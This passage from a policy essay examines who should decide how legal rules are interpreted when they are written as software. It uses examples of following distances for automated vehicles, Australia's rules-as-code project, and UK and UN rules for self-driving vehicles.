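A reviewer doesn't always provide much protection. Hartzog and colleagues themselves warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when there is reason to doubt it. Inefficient enforcement is also a crude way to show leniency, because it spares drivers the police happen to miss rather than those with a good excuse.

Pasquale (2019) argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that the essential safeguard is a responsible person who gives reasons in ordinary language. He imagines a red-light camera that takes a fine directly from a driver's bank account, with no appeal. No police officer's prejudice affects the fine, but the responsibility has only moved to the people who wrote the software. Pasquale thinks a chatbot that issues fishing licences makes sense, but in harder matters he wants software to assist lawyers, not replace them.

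Diver is mainly concerned with whether people can contest the result. People have time to argue about what a written rule means before anyone acts on it, whereas software applies one reading immediately, and the person affected may not realise that others exist. Ana could contest her fee much more easily if the office explained in its notice that it reads "reasonable excuse" narrowly and told her how to challenge that reading.

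Some writers also value vagueness for its effect on the people who must follow the law. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Shiffrin's argument that unclear rules can keep drivers alert. Her evidence includes "shared space" streets, where planners remove some signs and markings and drivers may slow down because they have to pay attention to one another. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) asks whether perfect compliance is a sensible ideal for fallible people.

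The case against discretion is that officials can use it unfairly. Arias and colleagues quote a 1953 description of administrative discretion as the "Trojan horse of the rule of law". Pasquale cites a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after an unexpected loss by a prominent college football team in the state. A legislature would not include that factor in a sentencing law. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this kind of bias by applying the same standard to everyone.

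Another advantage of software is that anyone with access can run the same case twice and change only the person's race, which is impossible with a judge. But a program that passes this test may still treat Ana like someone who forgot the appointment, which is unfair in a different way. Requiring officials to record their reasons would make biased decisions easier to find while still letting them make exceptions for a sick child, although an official can always write down a respectable reason for a prejudiced decision.

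Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will remove the need to choose between precise rules and flexible standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "micro-directives", a huge catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. A driver might receive a speed limit for a particular stretch of road in the current weather. This partly answers Hart's objection to settling questions "in the dark", because the command can depend on facts that no legislature could have foreseen.

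Somebody still has to settle the goal in advance. Suppose a government wants to minimise the combined cost of travel time and crashes, and models the cost per kilometre at speed $v$ as

$$C(v) = \frac{a}{v} + bv^2,$$

where $a$ reflects the value of people's time and $b$ the cost of crashes. The cost is lowest at

$$v = \left(\frac{a}{2b}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If this gives 60 mph on a dry road and rain doubles the risk of a crash, $b$ doubles and the limit falls to about 48 mph. The limit on a dry road would fall by the same amount if the government doubled the cost it assigns to each injury, so a driver who saw only the new limit could not tell whether the weather or the policy had changed.

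*AI and Microdirectives* (Schneier and Penney, 2023) proposes restricting such personalised commands to harmless areas of administration where they don't threaten fundamental rights, and requiring systems that people can understand and explain. Publishing the values of $a$ and $b$ would partly meet that requirement in this simple model, but a realistic model could have thousands of such numbers.

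Better prediction might also favour flexible standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* gives the example of Montana, which once replaced a fixed speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The main drawback of such a standard is that drivers can't be sure what it requires, but this matters less if software can predict how a court would apply it. A driver told that a court would probably accept 75 mph can still drive at 80 and argue that the speed was reasonable on an empty road, whereas a driver who exceeds a micro-directive can dispute little except the measurement.

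## Who should decide what the code says the law means?

Before disputing a speed limit that software calculated, a driver has to find out who chose the formula. It may have been a legislature, a government agency or a programmer at a private company. They differ in what they know and in their claim to authority, so a body suited to repairing a badly drafted clause may not be suited to deciding how closely one car may follow another.

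### Seven possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Legal authority | Knows most about | Cannot easily foresee | How an affected person can challenge the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Makes and amends statutes | The law's aims and the compromises behind it | New technology and unusual cases | Campaign, vote or, in some countries, bring a constitutional case |
| Drafting office | Words bills on instructions | Wording and links between statutes | How offices will apply the rule | Only through the legislature |
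| Agency or minister | Makes regulations where a statute allows it | Data and daily practice | Later court rulings | Appeal or judicial review |
| Court | Settles what the law means in a dispute | The facts and both sides' arguments | Effects on people outside the case | Appeal to a higher court |
| Programmer or software vendor | None, unless an official adopts the code | The software | Legal exceptions and context | Contest the decision that used the code |
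| Vehicle maker | Whatever the law leaves open | Sensors, brakes and driving data | How other makers' cars will behave | Complain to a regulator or sue after harm |
| Public, through consultation | Usually advises only | Local conditions and everyday effects | How technical settings interact | Press whoever makes the final decision |

The differences matter for thresholds such as the safe following distance. German law requires a "sufficient" distance, and in the Munich studies the gap at 108 km/h ranged from 11 to 49 metres, depending on the assumptions.

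A legislature could require a gap of two seconds between cars, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s. Drivers could understand the rule, and voters would know whom to blame for it. But 60 metres can be too short on an icy road. If the car in front can brake at 2.5 m/s², the car behind can manage only 2 m/s², and its driver takes one second to react, the formula for stopping distances gives a gap of 75 metres. On a dry road, a computer-driven car with good brakes needs much less than 60 metres, but the legislature would have to pass another Act to change the number.

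A drafting office would probably notice that "sufficient" depends on unstated reaction times and braking rates. It could propose a clause that lets a regulator set them, but it has no authority to choose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds itself. An agency with that power could test vehicles, publish values for each type and revise them as brakes improve. But if it relies on manufacturers for its data, it may come to see the problem as they do.

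A court would hear evidence from both sides about an actual crash. But a ruling that 12 metres was too short on a wet road at 108 km/h would not settle what distance an engineer should use for a dry road at 80 km/h. The ruling may also come years after thousands of cars have started using 12 metres.

A programmer might copy a reaction time from a research paper. The manufacturer is better informed because it knows how quickly its own car reacts and brakes, but it can't be sure how hard the car ahead will brake. It also has a commercial interest in short gaps if they make journeys faster. Someone hurt in a crash might not learn the number until a lawsuit.

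Most people can't check a braking rate, but they may notice something the formula leaves out. For example, a computer-driven car 11 metres behind may be able to stop in time but still frighten the driver in front, who doesn't know how fast it reacts.

An agency seems the best choice for this threshold, provided that the legislature has set the aim, manufacturers must supply their evidence, and a court can overrule the result.

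### Which choices belong to whom

A legislature should repair a drafting defect that changes results, such as the missing order of steps in Italy's electoral law, even if the repair is uncontroversial. If there is no time to amend the law before an election, the agency running the election may have to adopt a temporary interpretation and publish it before the vote.

Agencies are better than legislatures at setting thresholds that depend on measurement, such as braking distances. Other thresholds are mostly political. Testing can't determine how old a cyclist should be before riding through a red light, so it was reasonable for Utah's legislature to choose 16 itself.

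Ranking conflicting rules involves both kinds of judgement. A legislature can decide that making way for an ambulance matters more than staying in a lane, because that decision takes little engineering knowledge. But it could not sensibly rank every pair of rules in a traffic code, so regulators and manufacturers would have to settle the rest, as Lercher and colleagues propose.

Manufacturers have the weakest claim to set the tolerance for minor violations, because building that tolerance into every car turns police leniency into a general exception. If driving slightly faster is safer in traffic, the legislature can raise the limit or let a regulator make an exception. Human drivers could then ask for the same treatment, and the legislature or regulator would have to answer them publicly.

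### What a coder tries to be faithful to

When nobody else settles what a legal rule means, the programmer coding it does. Legal translators face a similar problem, and translation scholars distinguish three things a translator can try to preserve: the text, its legal effect as an instrument, and the function the client wants the translation to serve. A coder would treat a phrase such as "sufficient distance" differently depending on which of these they tried to preserve.

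| The coder is faithful to | Treatment of "sufficient distance" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Keeps it as a yes-or-no question for the user | A moving car has no user to ask |
| The legal instrument | Uses the purpose of the rule and court decisions to arrive at a stopping formula | Requires legal skill and a guess about what a court would say |
| The function | Chooses numbers that suit the client, perhaps 60 metres for a cautious insurer and 11 for a carmaker that wants faster journeys | The result may no longer represent the law |

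The computer scientists kept to the statute's text and left the courts' "undue hardship" tests out of their bankruptcy tools, so the tools omitted law that a debtor needed to know.

Canada treats the English and French versions of its statutes as equally authentic, and its translators act as co-drafters who may reword a passage to preserve its effect. A government could in theory give prose and code equal status too. But a translator can translate a vague English word into a vague French one, while a program that has to decide a case without human input needs a definition of the word.

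Fidelity to the legal instrument is the most defensible aim for a government's own code because it is closest to how courts read statutes. A private firm may have good reasons to prefer function. For example, a bank might want software stricter than the law to lower its risk of a penalty. A customer whom the bank turns away as a result should be able to find out that the bank was being cautious and that the law did not require the refusal.

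### When a software company makes the final choice

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which three legally trained coders encoded a 2019 Australian Act and a company chose how to interpret it. The Act requires issuers of financial products to specify which consumers each product is for.

1. The coders encoded what they could from the text and listed the ambiguous provisions.
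2. Academics and coders at Queensland University of Technology gathered other material on each ambiguity.
3. Realta Logic, the software company that funded the project, decided how to resolve it.
4. The coders wrote that decision into the code.

Under one provision, it must be "reasonable to conclude" that a product would "likely" suit the consumers in its target market. The coders could have copied these words into the program, but a business using it would still have had to interpret them. The team therefore turned to a guide from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that enforces the Act. In it, ASIC tells companies to describe the market using "objective, tangible parameters", which the provision does not require.

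Australian courts have held that such guidance has no legal effect. A company would still be prudent to follow it, since ASIC decides when to take action. But if software presents the guide's requirements as the law, it treats the regulator's opinion as a rule that Parliament did not pass. A court might require more or less of the company than the guide does.

Burdon and colleagues explain the team's choices with three "mindsets" borrowed from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. People with a technocratic mindset look for technological solutions, those with a coherentist mindset try to keep the law consistent, and those with a regulatory-instrumental mindset ask whether rules achieve their policy aims. In this project, the technocratic mindset was associated with literal readings, the coherentist one with context and court decisions, and the regulatory-instrumental one with ASIC's guide.

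In a published reply, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor doubted that the framework helps much. He found it odd to link literal reading with the mindset of someone who wants technology to achieve a social goal, since that person should presumably read a rule for its purpose. He also pointed out that putting ordinary language into logic is difficult whichever reading the coder prefers. Burdon and colleagues answered that they were describing tendencies they had seen in legal coding, not recommending that anyone match mindsets to readings.

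Sartor's objection is persuasive as a point about theory. The study is more useful as a record of who decided what. Realta's two founders are among the study's co-authors, and the article discloses the company's role, but a bank that bought the finished software could not learn of that role from the code. A vendor has reasons to favour readings that are easy to automate or that its customers like. Nothing in the study suggests that Realta did so, but an outsider would need a list of the company's decisions to check.

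### Recording the choices

Burdon and colleagues want coders to acknowledge and record their interpretive choices. A record of the choices about following distance might look like this, using values from the German motorway study.

```
Provision:   section 4(1), "a sufficient distance"
Question:    which reaction time should the formula use?
Options:     1 second (human) or 0.3 seconds (computer)
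Choice:      0.3 seconds
Effect:      11.1 m instead of 32.1 m at 108 km/h
Decided by:  name, office and date
Reason:      test results for this type of vehicle
Review:      after any court ruling on section 4(1)
```

A coder could write this record in a few minutes, and an injured person's lawyer could find the disputed number without reading the program. The rules-as-code advocate Matthew Waddington, whom Diver quotes, likewise wants coding to be "traceable to the legislation" and free of added assumptions about procedure. But any record contains only the choices somebody noticed. Comparing independent encodings before release can reveal others, but it roughly doubles the coding work, and someone must still decide which version is right.

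Drafting prose and code together may catch problems earlier, as the New Zealand team hoped, but it takes time from drafters, policy staff and programmers before anyone knows whether the bill will pass. If the programmers work for a ministry, the executive also gets to interpret the bill in detail before Parliament has voted on its wording. Most legislators cannot read code, so they would need worked examples to see what they were approving.

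Examples would also help in a public consultation, because people who can't program could respond to them. An agency could publish a draft regulation with its code and ask whether a benefit claimant or driver in a given situation should get the result the code produces. Companies would still have more time and money to respond than most individuals, so an agency that simply counted replies would give them too much influence.

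### Asking a court to ignore the code

A person could also have a right to a fresh decision from a court that reads the statute and gives the program's answer no weight. The OECD's proposal that legal text remain binding lends some support to this idea. But Diver warns that people may treat a benefits calculator as legally accurate even when it is wrong. The right would be of little use to a claimant who didn't know that the agency had chosen one of two readings, or who couldn't afford to go to court.

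An agency could make the right to appeal more useful by explaining in each decision letter how it interprets the law, and by not collecting the debt while a claimant appeals. It would also need to apply a ruling to everyone in the same position, which did not happen when tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging.

If a court rejects official code, a business that had followed it in good faith can reasonably object to paying a penalty. The legislature could excuse the business's past conduct and still require it to change its software. Without some such protection, businesses would have little reason to use official code.

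The question of who decides comes up again when the code is updated after a court ruling. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that systems controlling AI agents take account of the court decisions in force at the time of each action. This could put a new judgment into effect quickly, but somebody would first have to decide what it means for cases the court did not consider.

Reviewing code before release matters more for vehicles than for benefits, because a court can order an agency to return money but can't undo a fatal crash.

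### How Britain divides the task

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides decisions about automated vehicles in Great Britain between Parliament, ministers and companies. Parliament set the test that a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Secretary of State for Transport must write a statement of principles for judging safety, after consulting representatives of industry, road users and road-safety groups. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety overall.

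Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before ministers can authorise any vehicle. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. This makes updates quicker, but a weaker standard could take effect if members were not paying attention. Ministers had more freedom under an Act of 2018, which let them list vehicles as automated at their own discretion, although they had not listed any (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

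Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for keeping it up to the standard. Under section 47 of the Act, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of an offence that arises from how the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains a draft statement of ten principles, none of which specifies a following distance. The explanation of one principle calls for "safe margins" in different road and weather conditions, so a company would presumably propose its own gap and officials would judge whether a vehicle using it drove safely enough.

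Another principle would limit how companies choose such numbers. If a company relies on data from human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and obeying the traffic rules. The company could not simply copy average behaviour, which includes tailgating.

The draft also expects vehicles to follow the Highway Code, so even the Code's non-binding "should" rules could affect whether a vehicle gets authorisation.

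Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles and a trial fleet covers 1 million. If the fleet is as safe as those drivers, the chance of no serious crash is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. If it is twice as dangerous, the chance is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the two.

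The department instead plans to assess behaviour, such as how a vehicle responds to hazards. In six public workshops it commissioned, participants gave moderate support to "careful and competent" but often found the phrase ambiguous. Some suggested using the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly compares automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Either benchmark would make the standard clearer without requiring years of crash data.

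Under the Act, ministers also largely decide how far to tolerate violations. A vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low", so Parliament accepted that some violations would happen. Yet the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single infraction. Ministers therefore have much the same choice as a police officer who sees a driver speeding, except that their decision can affect every vehicle of the same type.

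Companies can appeal against a suspension under the Act. An injured pedestrian who thought the government should never have authorised the vehicle would find it harder to challenge that decision, partly because the reasons for the vehicle's behaviour may be difficult to obtain. The department left explainability out of the principles and said that other parts of the regulations would deal with it better.

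### Delay and local control

The British system was not yet operating in late 2026. The government asked for evidence in June 2025, and its consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), published by the Transport Committee, the minister expected the full framework by late 2027, more than three years after the Act passed.

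Delaying automated vehicles could lead to avoidable injuries if they are safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. The department decided not to require more than "careful and competent" driving, partly because a higher standard could delay such benefits. Some respondents thought this was unambitious, given what the vehicles can do.

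A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services shows how national and local authorities can disagree about who should decide. The government issues the permits, but in London it first needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argued in October that the whole power should move to Transport for London, which already licenses taxis. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads.

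Transport for London knows London's roads better than a ministry does, so it has a good claim to decide where and when services run, but a weaker one to set technical thresholds. If every city chose its own braking assumptions, a car might have to change its following distance at the city boundary, and other drivers would have no way of knowing why.

### The United States and the new UN rules

American states write their own traffic laws, while NHTSA, a federal agency, regulates vehicle safety. Companies choose many of the thresholds in between, as Tesla did with its 5.6 mph limit for rolling stops. This lets companies move quickly and adjust their software as they learn. But the public had no chance to comment on Tesla's figure beforehand, and the states whose laws the cars were breaking had not agreed to it.

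The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). A manufacturer must build a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads (summary in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and keep reporting on its vehicles after they go on sale.

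A safety case would let a manufacturer justify calculating following distance with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds if its car reacts that fast, instead of using a value meant for human drivers. But the company chooses the argument and produces most of the evidence, so the regulator needs enough expert staff to identify tests the company should have run but didn't. If the regulator has to rely on industry for that expertise, its approval may add little assurance.

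The rules use the same general standard as Britain's draft, which is to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport favours this alignment because it makes entering new markets cheaper for companies. A common standard also makes it awkward for one country to set a stricter rule, since that could delay sales there.

Countries can still add detail. China helped write the UN rules and is preparing mandatory national standards with more specific technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States has also endorsed the UN rules, UN official François Guichard told Xinhua in *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Endorsement does not change any state's traffic code, so a car that satisfies the UN standard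 could still get a ticket in California.
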